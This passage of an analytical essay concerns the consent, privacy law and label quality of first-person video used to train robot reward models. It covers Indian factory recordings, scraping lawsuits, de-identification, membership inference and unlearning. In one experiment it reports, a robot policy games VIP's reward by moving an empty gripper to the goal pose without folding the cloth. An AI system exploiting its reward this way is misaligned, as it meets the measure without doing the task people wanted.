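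Egolab promised factory owners that workers "opt in voluntarily" and "can withdraw anytime", but supervisors kept telling workers to put the cameras back on. In Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, workers at one of the factories say that nobody obtained their consent, orally or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations told Scroll that the company had taken consent "in our own way" but did not explain how. Build AI had already released Egocentric-100K when it bought Egolab in March 2026, so these workers' recordings are not evidence of how that dataset was made.

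A recording that another company can sell to robot makers is a separate product from the shirts a garment worker is paid to sew, so the worker's wage doesn't cover it. An employer could argue that wages already pay for what happens during a shift, and that factories film their workers anyway. That argument has some force for security cameras, but less for footage made to be sold. In return for the footage, Egolab offered the factories a free report on how efficiently their staff worked, while the workers got a carton of mango drink.

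A woman in Chennai earns about 250 rupees, or $3, an hour filming her own chores for Objectways, a data company with offices in Karur, according to Devadasan in *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots*. Kirubakaran earns roughly 40 cents an hour, based on the hours NPR gives. This kind of recording therefore has a market price, but a worker who doesn't know what she is producing cannot ask for that price.

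### Can someone who needs the money refuse?

Telling people what the footage is for does not resolve every concern about consent. In May 2026 a staffing company called Instawork began paying stallholders and shopkeepers in a Bengaluru market to wear cameras. Its representatives explained that the footage would train robots, and told several of them that the robots might one day do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor who owns a shop there, told Kava that it "doesn't feel okay", but that she was being paid (*Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, 2026). The rate began at 300 rupees an hour and dropped to 200 within days, and the workers had nothing in writing to hold Instawork to.

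Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, told Kava that agreement under these conditions does not make the arrangement legitimate. He cited a 1982 judgment in which India's Supreme Court accepted that poverty can make labour forced. Taken to its conclusion, though, his argument would also rule out much of the other low-paid work these vendors might do, and Sushmitha might reasonably resent anyone who protected her by taking the offer away. His argument is more persuasive when applied to the terms of the work. Instawork provided no written rate and no way to dispute changes to it, and people need these protections more when they can't afford to turn down an offer.

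Refusing the camera also carries different risks for Sushmitha and Kirubakaran. Sushmitha owns her shop, so if she refuses, she loses the extra income but keeps her business. When the camera comes through an employer, refusing it may put the job at risk. The sewing worker whom 易 interviewed is somewhere in between. Her factory in China offers 10 yuan an hour on top of her wages for wearing a camera, and many of her colleagues don't much care where the videos go. They can still consent, as long as someone has told them what they are agreeing to. That can be hard to arrange in China, because an order for footage may pass through several layers of subcontractors before it reaches the person who wears the camera.

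### What withdrawal can achieve

Instawork says that contributors can leave and ask it to delete their data, but none of the workers Kava interviewed had heard of this. Even for workers who know about it, deletion is easy only before training. Once a clip has helped to set the model's parameters, the most reliable way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which may be very expensive.

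Publishing the footage makes withdrawal even harder. The site that hosts Egocentric-100K counted 245,334 downloads in a month, and Build AI cannot retrieve the copies. Amirian and colleagues released their recordings under a licence that allows anyone to use them for any purpose, including commercial ones. They describe no way to withdraw in their documentation's answers on consent. It would be more honest to give contributors a deadline for withdrawing and tell them what cannot be undone after it.

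One worker's withdrawal would also barely change the learned reward, since the average worker in Egocentric-100K supplied about 0.007% of the hours. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology and society in India, told Scroll that consent is therefore the wrong focus. She argues for collective rights over such data because the effects fall on workers as a group. The events near Delhi give her some support. Workers there stopped wearing the cameras, or kept taking them off and putting them back on to spoil the footage, and both factories ended the recording after two weeks. However, collective bargaining would not replace individual consent, because a union could negotiate a good price for footage that one of its members would still rather not make.

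### People who agreed to something else, or to nothing

The cameras often record people other than the wearer. When a grocer in the Bengaluru market wore one, it filmed his customers handing over money. In a sample report, Egolab complained about workers from other stations "gathering near the wearer of CAM 02", so people without cameras could be recorded if they stopped to chat. Most bystanders don't know they are being filmed. They could refuse only by staying away, and they wouldn't know whom to ask to delete the footage.

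Amirian and colleagues cut out segments in which software detects a child or another person's face. This reduces the harm to bystanders, who still have not agreed to anything. Removing those segments is probably enough for a customer who appears only as a pair of hands for two seconds, but it is less satisfactory for a husband who is in the kitchen with the camera every day.

People who upload videos have agreed to a platform's terms. YouTube's terms allow other users to watch a video through the site and prohibit automated downloading without permission. An uploader who read them carefully would have no reason to expect a robotics company to copy her video and train a model on it. Deleting the video now would not delete those copies. The uploader also may not be the person in the video. If a man films his mother making dumplings and posts the result, his agreement to YouTube's terms does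 not count as hers.

Research volunteers are more likely to have known what they were agreeing to, though "research" can cover many uses. The EPIC-KITCHENS licence forbids commercial use, so a volunteer could reasonably expect that video of her cooking would not be used to build a product. In a lawsuit over scraped video, YouTube creators accuse Snap, the company behind Snapchat, of using datasets made only for academic research to build features for its app, Dataconomy reports. Medical researchers sometimes ask donors for broad consent to future studies that nobody can yet describe, and a committee reviews each study. That might work for household video, but broad consent to research still wouldn't cover a commercial robot unless the form had mentioned one.

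### Does posting a video in public permit its reuse?

Companies that scrape videos often defend the practice by saying the videos were public. According to Chawake (2026), in *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*, Apple argued in court that the videos of the YouTube creators suing it had never been locked down. The argument has some appeal. Someone who posts a video of herself repairing a tap invites strangers to learn from it, and has no right to approve each one. A reward model also learns from the video, without showing it to anyone. If every new use needed fresh permission, search engines and historians would also struggle to do their work.

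The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides a reply. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that information moves between people under the norms of a particular setting, so it can't simply be classed as private or public. Whether sharing it is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells her doctor about an illness in confidence, the doctor breaks the norms of that setting by telling the patient's employer, even if several nurses already know.

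The tap video still shows the same person doing the same plumbing, but the recipient changes from people with leaking taps to a company, and the terms change from watching to bulk copying and training. Under the theory, this break with established norms is a reason for suspicion, so the company has to justify it with more than the fact that anyone could watch the video.

Defenders of reuse must accept that posting a video can permit reuse only of what the uploader was entitled to share. Their argument is therefore weak for the mother making dumplings, weaker for a passer-by, and irrelevant to Kirubakaran, who posted nothing. Nissenbaum's side must accept that norms change and that a new use can be legitimate if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norms did. Many uploaders might welcome the use of their videos to train a robot that helps disabled people cook, for example.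 The contextual view seems stronger to the extent that it requires reuse to be justified rather than forbidding it outright. It gives less guidance on who should judge the justification, which at present is usually the company that wants the videos.

### The creators' lawsuits

Courts in the United States are considering the narrower question of whether scraping YouTube videos violates the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A creator makes this claim in *Chmura v. Snap* (2026), a proposed class action. If anyone can watch a video, it is not obvious what is left to bypass. Creators suing Snap answered that watching a controlled stream does not amount to "access" under the Act, according to MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026).

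Judges have so far been willing to let several of these cases continue:

- In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that Snap must face the creators' claims, as reported in MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- In early October a California judge refused to dismiss a suit against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had harmed the creators and bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections.
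- A week later Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the suit against Apple to proceed, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).
- A judge in New York has done the same with a suit against Runway, a maker of video-generation software, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

These rulings find the complaints sufficient to proceed, but they do not establish that any of the companies broke the law. The suits against Snap, ByteDance and Apple also concern systems that generate images or video, so even a victory for the creators would not settle how the law treats a reward model. The plaintiffs run channels, and the Act's rule protects copyrighted works, which gives little help to someone who merely appears in one.

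Proving that a company used a particular video is also difficult. An investigation by *The Atlantic* found more than 15.8 million YouTube videos in AI training datasets, according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*. But the magazine warns users of its search tool that a company may have left out any given video when training a model. Amazon relied on this kind of gap in asking a Seattle court to dismiss a similar suit, arguing that the creators had failed to connect it to certain datasets and that their allegations were therefore "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. Someone who suspects that Qwen3-VL learned from a video of her kitchen would face the same obstacle.

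## What can the footage reveal about the people filmed, and what does the law allow?

Anyone who obtains a video of household work can see faces, letters and the inside of the home. Software can infer things the video doesn't show directly, such as who was wearing the camera. Someone who never sees the video might still learn some of what it shows from a model trained on it.

### What a camera picks up besides the task

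A head camera points wherever the wearer looks, so it records the letters and messages she reads while cooking. More than two-thirds of the footage in *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) has sound, and 491 hours come with three-dimensional scans of the places where people filmed. A scan of a home is of little use for teaching a robot to wash up, but it might help a burglar. Household members and visitors appear even in *Ego-OSCAR* (2026), whose contributors made first-person recordings of their own chores with the permission of whoever owned the space.

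People disagree about which parts of a recording are private. In *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked ten people to wear smart glasses in daily life and then mark whatever they wanted hidden. Some hid the shipping labels on parcels, while others didn't mind them. Several hid the label on a pill bottle but left the bottle visible. Two participants hid what they considered bad habits. One hid their legs because they were shaking, and the other hid their hands while cracking their knuckles.

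Wang and Zhang built a program to predict such choices. It scored about 57% with no data on the wearer's earlier decisions and about 96% with data on all of them, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. A general list of sensitive objects is therefore a poor guide to what a particular person would want to hide.

### Identifying someone whose face never appears

Routines can reveal a lot about people even without a readable label. A woman who takes tablets at eight every morning may have a chronic illness, and a household that eats before dawn for a month is probably observing Ramadan. The brands in the cupboard hint at income, and the number of toothbrushes suggests how many people live there.

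*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much software can infer about the person wearing the camera. Its benchmark contains 5,625 clips from Ego-Exo4D, which shows skilled activities from the wearer's viewpoint and from outside at the same time, and 4,000 clips from Charades-Ego, which 112 people filmed in their homes. Crowd workers labelled each wearer's gender, race and age group from the outside views, so the labels record how people looked to strangers. The researchers then gave various models only the first-person view. To test whether a model could identify a person or place, they had it pick out another video of the same person or place from a collection.

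The table gives the best results on Ego-Exo4D. For gender, race and age, "guessing" means always choosing the most common group.

| What the model had to find | Guessing | Unmodified model | Model with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Race (three groups) | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| Age group | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Same wearer in another first-person video | 0.6% | 4.9% | 81.3% |
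| Same wearer filmed from outside | 0.6% | 7.3% | 50.3% |
| Same place | not given | 28.6% | 89.2% |

The age result is unimpressive when compared with guessing. Li and colleagues' summary also lists identity among the attributes that unmodified models recover with 70–80% accuracy, but in their own results the accuracy for identity is below 8%.

After extra training, a model can match two first-person videos of the same person about four times in five. Some of that success may come from recognising the room, since people tend to film in the same places, but recognising a wearer's kitchen can also reveal who she is. A model trained on Ego-Exo4D still matched 72% of the wearers in Charades-Ego, whom it had never seen. These tests used fairly small collections, and finding one person among millions would be much harder.

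Li and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on the part of the image showing the wearer's hands, which is also what robotics researchers most want to see.

### What blurring removes and what it leaves

De-identification means removing the details that show who somebody is. Ego4D's partner universities screened their footage by hand and ran software to find faces and number plates. Reviewers then corrected the software's mistakes and blurred names, addresses, phone screens and tattoos by hand. In about 612 hours of footage, faces are left unblurred because the participants agreed to it.

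Grauman and colleagues estimate that this took 780 hours of labour for 500 hours of video at Carnegie Mellon, including two complete passes through the footage. At that rate, Egocentric-100K would take one person working full time about 75 years.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to rely on software. *EgoBlur* (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023) describes the program that Meta built for its research glasses. The program blurs faces and number plates and leaves everything else alone. It found 99.8% of the faces in a collection of posed videos and about 94% in colour video from the glasses, but only 43% of faces cut off by the edge of the picture. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, added another round of detection because EgoBlur can miss faces that are side-on or partly hidden.

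Blurring faces can also damage the part of the picture that robots learn from. For *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,000 hours of paid work in 11 countries with cameras mounted in a hat. A standard face detector found only a quarter of the faces in their test footage, so they trained their own. At one setting, it found 88% of faces but made an average of one false detection every five frames, often blurring hands or tools. They released the dataset with a stricter setting that finds 77% of faces and makes a quarter as many false detections. Blurring a face in the frames before and after each detection covers some of the faces the detector misses.

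Faces seem to matter little for learning manipulation. In *HABIT* (2026), researchers retrained a robot policy on face-blurred data for six tasks, such as serving food and sorting waste. In 20 attempts at each task, the number of successes never changed by more than one. The experiment tested policies rather than rewards, but a reward for opening a drawer should need faces even less. Blurring might weaken a reward for handing someone a hot drink, because a wince is good evidence that the robot did it badly.

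Blurring also doesn't stop image models from developing units that respond to faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports such units in models trained on blurred faces, including some that respond mainly to women's or Asian faces. Face blurring also leaves gait, clothes and body shape visible, and *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training* (2023) points out that people can recognise one another by these.

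### Can a model that outputs one number leak its training footage?

An attacker may want to know only whether a particular clip helped train a model. Testing for this is called membership inference. It works because models often behave a little differently on examples they have already seen, for instance by making smaller errors. The test doesn't require the model to play back video, so a reward model can be a target even though it seems safer than a model that generates images.

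A small output doesn't rule this out. RoboReward gives a mark from 1 to 5, which carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, and the answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one. The attacker can also ask for marks on many parts of the same clip.

Nobody appears to have published a membership test on a reward model learned from video, but one could use the model's progress estimates. PROGRESSOR's training labels rise with elapsed time, even while a cook is looking for a spoon. During the search, the estimate should stay fairly steady if the model has learned about cooking in general, but it may rise as the labels did if the model has memorised the clip. Anyone with the clip could check whether the estimate rises.

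The closest evidence comes from other kinds of model, and it varies widely. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on half of a set of demonstrations, then tried to identify which demonstrations had been used. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training example is rated more likely to have been used than a randomly chosen example from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. For the OpenVLA policy, comparing the robot's chosen movements with the demonstrated ones gave an AUC of 0.92, and measuring the smoothness of the movements across a whole demonstration gave 0.999.

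Peng and colleagues note that developers often train such policies for many rounds on small datasets, which encourages memorising. A reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of clips should leak less of its training data. But one adapted to a single household with a few dozen recordings could leak them much as those policies do.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models*, got weaker results from a model that describes videos in words. They had the model describe videos at a low and a high randomness setting, and used how much the descriptions differed to judge whether a video had been in the training data. The method had an AUC of 0.68 and was correct 63% of the time. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the training videos and the comparison videos came from different datasets, and the results could partly reflect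 differences between the datasets.

Encoders such as VIP give an attacker more information than the reward alone, since anyone who has the encoder can also read the whole embedding from which the reward is computed. *EncoderMI* (2021) infers whether an image was used in training by checking how similar the embeddings of altered copies are, because some encoders make them unusually similar for training images. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) found that image models trained without labels can memorise details of particular images, though some training methods were much more resistant than others.

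Membership inference could also help the people filmed. An attacker must already have a copy of the clip to run the test, so it often reveals little new about the clip's contents. A YouTube creator has copies of her own videos, and a reliable test could help her show that a company trained on them. But a method like Song and colleagues' would be wrong more than a third of the time, which is too often to support an accusation.

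An attacker can also recover the reward from a robot's policy by applying inverse reinforcement learning to its behaviour. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) tested this attack on policies protected by differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no single record changes the result much, and found that they still failed to protect the reward. A reward pooled from thousands of kitchens would reveal mainly common preferences, such as wanting drawers closed, but a robot adapted to one family could reveal more about that family. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, point out that anyone who runs a personalised policy can observe its owner's preferences, such as the foods they like. They propose giving each user a key, without which the robot goes back to its general behaviour.

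### European data-protection law

Hughes and colleagues leave compliance with privacy law to their partner in each country, and the partners' duties differ greatly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person whom someone could identify by means reasonably likely to be used. Given the EgoPrivacy results, it is hard to argue that blurring faces takes first-person video outside the regulation.

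A developer needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interests". Legitimate interests doesn't require anyone's permission, but the developer must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Training a kitchen robot would probably count as a legitimate interest. The need for the data is easier to dispute if a few hundred paid volunteers could supply equally good footage. The balance between the developer's interest and people's rights depends partly on whether those people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, which favours a project that recruits volunteers over a company that scrapes home videos.

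Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, including health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. To use such data, a developer relying on legitimate interests also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent or the person having plainly made the information public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can fall into a special category even if it reveals such a fact only indirectly, as when the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation. A pill bottle or a prayer mat in a video could similarly reveal information about health or religion. Read strictly, the ruling would bring much ordinary home video under the stricter rules, but it is unclear how strictly regulators would apply it.

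In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous because it stores parameters instead of records. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant. The Board expects developers to document this and names membership inference among the attacks to consider. A developer who argues that a reward model is anonymous because it outputs only a number would therefore need evidence, and there is little published research to cite.

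The Opinion does not analyse special categories of personal data, and it guides regulators but does not bind courts. The rules described above predate the European Commission's November 2025 proposal for GDPR changes that would make AI training easier to justify.

### Illinois and India

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known biometric law in the United States. A company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face or hand geometry, and it may not sell any of these. People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person count as one violation.

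An ordinary video is not a biometric identifier under the Act, but measurements taken from it might be. RoboCap-10k gives the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on each hand in every frame. Whether these positions count as a scan of hand geometry probably depends on whether they could identify anyone. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta, holding that the numerical "face signatures" at issue fell outside the Act because they could not identify people. The Act also gives employees limited protection, because an employer may make signing the release a condition of the job.

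India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent that is free, specific and informed, with a notice stating the purpose. Shoba Kirubakaran, the apron packer in Karur, received no such notice. However, the rules that the government issued in November 2025 give companies until May 2027 to meet most of these duties.

The Act also lets an employer process data without consent "for the purposes of employment". A factory could argue that this covers anything filmed during a shift, but the Act's examples concern preventing losses to the employer and providing benefits to staff, and selling footage to robot makers resembles neither. If a worker successfully challenged the factory's argument, the regulator could fine the company, but the money would go to the state. The Act protects people who post videos of themselves even less, because it excludes personal data they have made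 public.

### What deletion can mean after training

Taking a dataset offline rarely removes it from use. In 2019 Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a dataset of surveillance video of more than 2,000 people on its campus. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found in 2021 that researchers were still using copies of it and datasets derived from it.

Regulators can go further and order a company to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. In 2023 the Commission required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Opinion 28/2024 says European regulators may also order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed data if milder measures would not be enough.

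These orders apply to unlawful training, so they don't help a volunteer who agreed and later changes her mind. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make the earlier training unlawful. She can have her recordings erased, but she has a claim against the model only if it still contains her personal data. Someone the company never asked for consent may therefore have a stronger case for deleting the model than someone who gave consent and later withdrew it.

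Machine unlearning is meant to remove one person's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a design that divides the training data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' outputs. With 20 shards, removing one person means retraining one small model, which takes about a twentieth of the usual computation. The saving shrinks quickly as more people leave. If 20 people withdraw and their data is scattered at random, about 13 of the 20 models will need retraining on average. Small models may also perform worse, and developers must choose this design before training begins.

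Other methods adjust a finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the clip. They take less computation, but the result is hard to verify. If a membership test is negative, the clip's influence may be gone, or the test may be too weak to detect it.

Learned rewards also make deletion harder, because a clip's influence passes through several models. The clip may help train an encoder, which someone else uses to build a reward, which then trains a policy. Unlearning the clip in the encoder does not change a policy that has already finished training. The robot's owner may not know which footage contributed to the reward. To make deletion effective, a developer would need to record which encoder and reward produced each policy, and retrain the policies on a schedule.

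### Should research be exempt?

The GDPR gives researchers considerable leeway. They may often reuse data collected for another purpose, and they can refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously impair the work. India's Act exempts research that meets government standards and isn't used to make decisions about particular people. The Illinois law has no general research exemption.

There are good reasons for such exemptions. If a dataset changes whenever someone withdraws, other scientists can't repeat an experiment or compare two reward models fairly. Asking thousands of past volunteers about every new study would be slow, and researchers could no longer reach many of them. Strict rules might also favour large companies, which can pay for new footage and lawyers, over the university groups most likely to publish these systems' flaws.

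Research on learned rewards gets used commercially. A university can train an encoder on exempt footage and publish the encoder, and a company can then build a product on it without handling any of the video. The European exemption can also cover privately funded research, so a robot maker may claim it directly. The people filmed risk exposure whether or not a scientist holds the copy.

An exemption that depends on how the footage is used would address most of this. Researchers could keep footage on controlled servers and refuse deletion requests that would ruin a study, as long as nobody put the resulting models into a product without a fresh legal basis. This would delay some useful robots and be hard to enforce once a model is public, but it would give volunteers who agreed to help science a reason to believe they were doing so.

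## What happens when the labels are wrong and failures are missing?

A reward learned from video depends on the captions, clip times, action names and progress labels that people or programs attached to the footage, and all of these contain errors. A model trained on millions of clips largely averages out random errors. But an error in the same direction in every clip ends up in the reward, and more footage of the same kind won't remove it.

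### Captions that don't match the picture

Scraped instructional video has the noisiest captions. In HowTo100M, the collection used to train RoboCLIP's encoder, the caption is whatever the person in the video was saying, often transcribed by software. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019), in *HowTo100M*, checked 400 random captions against their clips and found that 51% of the clips showed at least one object or action the caption mentioned. This test is generous, because "now take the pan" passes if a pan is in view. Mismatches typically occur when people ask viewers to subscribe, or describe a step before or after doing it.

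Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, applied a stricter test to 80 of the videos, about 10 hours of footage. They could match only 30% of the spoken sentences to anything on screen. A cook's remark about the flavour of a sauce, for example, describes nothing a camera can show. The speaker described something while it was happening in only 15% of the sentences.

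Even so, the model that Miech and colleagues trained on these captions beat models trained on much smaller, hand-captioned collections at finding steps in instructional videos. They also tried to pick out the correct pairs automatically, but this didn't improve the results. Han and colleagues had more success using two networks that each predicted where a sentence belonged, and correcting the time stamp only where the predictions overlapped. Captions unrelated to the picture, such as requests to subscribe, mostly waste footage. They can accompany any picture, so a model probably learns very little from them, right or wrong.

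EPIC-KITCHENS has much cleaner labels. Its volunteers watched their own recordings and named each action aloud. Crowd workers then marked where each action started and ended. Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, checked 300 random samples and found errors in 3.3% of the verbs, 6.0% of the nouns and 5.7% of the clip boundaries.

Those rates leave out actions that nobody mentioned. The volunteers named "open" more often than "close", apparently because their attention had already moved to the next thing. This error skews the labels toward opening. Anyone who builds a reward by searching the labels will find more examples of people opening cupboards than closing them, and a robot could end up better at opening them than closing them.

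The label error rate in some newer collections is unknown. Amirian and colleagues state that software wrote the descriptions in HubEgo-100K and estimated how much of each recording shows the person on task. No human reviewer has audited the descriptions or the estimates.

### Vague names and uncertain boundaries

*What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?* (2023) sorts about a million Ego4D clips into 60 kinds of action. The people who described the clips often used "put" and "drop" interchangeably, and often wrongly, perhaps because many were not native speakers of English. A network trained on the descriptions then labelled about 16% of the "drop" clips as "put" and about 10% of the "put" clips as "drop". Some of those answers may have been right, since the original labels were unreliable. But the difference between putting a plate down and dropping it is a basic standard of care,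 and a reward learned from these words will have trouble capturing it.

Other labels are correct but contain little detail. Only 15% of the descriptions in EPIC-KITCHENS are unique sentences, and only 22% in Ego4D. The figure is 81% for *HD-EPIC* (2025), whose participants also explained how and why they did things where this was relevant. The gap is partly due to HD-EPIC's much smaller size, which makes repetition less likely. Still, its instructions produced descriptions such as "pick plate from a lower shelf using the left hand", which is more detailed than "pick up plate".

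People also disagree about when an action begins and ends. In *Trespassing the Boundaries*, Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017) asked five annotators to mark the same actions. They measured agreement between each pair by dividing the time both had marked by the time either had marked. The average was 0.63, the score two annotators would get if one marked ten seconds of pouring and the other marked only 6.3 of those seconds. In an existing dataset, they found a 3-second clip labeled "cut pepper" that shows a single slice, and an 80-second clip with the same label that covers the whole pepper.

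Moving the labelled start and end of each action by up to two seconds, while keeping at least half of the overlap with the original label, cut the accuracy of action-recognition software by as much as 10 percentage points. Agreement between annotators rose substantially, to 0.83, when Moltisanti and colleagues gave them a definition based on a psychological model of the phases of an action.

Where a clip ends matters most for a progress reward. If a clip of someone chopping a pepper stops at the last cut, clearing up the seeds isn't counted as part of the job. If it keeps running while the cook chats, the fully chopped pepper looks only partly done.

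### Elapsed time as progress

Progress labels computed from elapsed time contain errors even when every caption and boundary is right. Suppose a task takes 100 frames of work, and the person stops for 40 frames after frame 30 to answer the door. The recording now has 140 frames, and the labels are:

- before the pause: 30/140 ≈ 0.21
- after the pause: 70/140 = 0.50

The person has earned 0.29 by standing still, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. A person who did the same work without stopping would have a label of 0.30 at this point.

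A model may learn only part of this error. If it takes one image at a time and the 40 frames look identical, it must give them the same score, and training with squared error would push that score towards their average label of about 0.36. A model that also receives the preceding frames could learn to raise its estimate as time passes.

VIP's values have the same problem. In the example, the value would rise from about −44.6 to about −37.8 while the cook was at the door, between 110 and 70 steps before the goal.

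*UR-VC* (2026) points out that a time label treats every frame of a recording alike. In the example, each frame adds 1/140 to the label, whether the person is making progress, waiting, or undoing earlier work. Pace also distorts comparisons between people, because a slow worker's nearly finished shelf can get a lower label than a fast worker's half-finished one.

Elapsed time has some merit as a measure. Threading a needle is slow because it is difficult, and a time label gives the difficult part most of the credit. People also pause at different moments, so some of the distortion averages out with enough recordings of one task, unless nearly everyone stops at the same moment, for instance to look for the right lid.

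Time labels also make it hard to tell whether a model uses the image at all. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) tested programs that estimate how much of an activity is complete. None of them beat a baseline that only counted frames on real video. The same programs did use the image on artificial videos whose appearance directly showed how much was complete. De Boer and colleagues conclude that the real datasets don't define the problem well enough. More recent reward models start from much stronger vision-language models, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a test of only steady, successful recordings still can't separate real progress from the passing of time.

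The practice continues because time labels are free. *RynnValue* (August 2026) computes its labels from time stamps, after cutting off anything that happens once the task is complete. Other developers ask annotators to mark stages, as in *SARM* (2025), a reward model for long tasks. Suppose one stage covers frames 25 to 50 of the work in the example and counts for a quarter of the task. The pause stretches that stage from 25 frames to 65, so the label rises by 0.25 × 40/65, or about 0.15, while the person stands still. The error is roughly half as large as with time labels, and the label is correct again by the end of the stage.

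### Scoring the motion of objects

Verghese and Atkeson do without progress labels. Their motion model predicts where each of a grid of points on the object, such as the microwave, will be in the next frame. The reward at step t is

rₜ = Σ max(0, (Δp̂ · Δp) / (‖Δp̂‖ ‖Δp‖))

Here Δp is a point's movement from one frame to the next, Δp̂ is the movement the model predicted, and the sum covers all tracked points on the object. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. A point that moves in exactly the predicted direction adds 1, one that is 30 degrees off adds about 0.87, and one that moves at a right angle or backwards adds nothing.

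If someone in the footage hesitates, the hesitation affects the predicted motion at that moment but doesn't lower the score of everything before it. Verghese and Atkeson also deal with careless clip boundaries by cutting the parts where the object is out of sight. Elapsed time still has a small role because the model takes the fraction of the clip that has passed as an input, so a long pause can make its predictions less accurate.

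The formula ignores speed, a gap that matters more for the question of care. It divides by the lengths of the two movements, which leaves only their directions. At any given step, the robot earns as much for yanking a door open as for easing it open.

To compare this reward with VIP, Verghese and Atkeson ran their microwave procedure on three tasks, with 10 steered demonstrations for the starting policy and 100 practice attempts. They repeated the practice three times with each reward and tested the policy 20 times after each run. The table gives the average success rates.

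| Task | Starting policy | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

The robot did worse at all three tasks after practising with VIP's reward than it did without practice. Motion prediction did better than VIP on every task, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only three runs and the results varied a good deal. For the microwave, VIP's success rate had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across the runs.

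The comparison is not quite equal, because VIP is a general encoder that can score any task given a goal photograph, while Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion model for each task on clips of people doing it. VIP also did better when the robot had more practice. In simulation, with 300,000 steps instead of roughly 15,000, it matched the motion reward at opening a cabinet but still fell behind on the microwave.

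VIP's failures are more revealing than the averages. To fold the cloth, the robot had to grasp one corner, carry it across and lay it on the opposite corner. In one run it learned to skip the grasp, move its empty gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop there. The goal photograph showed the gripper above two stacked corners, and VIP's reward evidently depended more on the gripper than on the cloth. In another attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. VIP gave this some positive reward even though the door never moved, while the motion reward gave it none.

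Both mistakes reflect a gap in VIP's training clips, which show many hands reaching the right place with the task done but very few reaching it with the task undone. Training therefore did little to teach the model to distinguish the two. The mistakes are unrelated to pauses, so a better measure of time would not have fixed them.

### Footage of success

Household footage contains mishaps. EPIC-KITCHENS is unscripted, and people in it search for things, change their minds and get surprised. But the labels name actions and don't mark which attempts failed. Footage that companies buy may contain even fewer failures, since some platforms refuse to pay for clips of incomplete tasks. Robotics laboratories also leave failures out, because they mostly collect demonstrations for robots to copy and don't want the robots to copy mistakes.

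Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this shortage makes reward models too generous. They tested three models, none of which learned from human video alone:

- ReWiND learned from a large pool of expert robot demonstrations, with elapsed time as the progress label. Its examples of failure were successful recordings that a program had altered.
- GVL ran on GPT-5 this time, again with no further training.
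- Dopamine was a vision-language model with further training on progress labels generated by rules.

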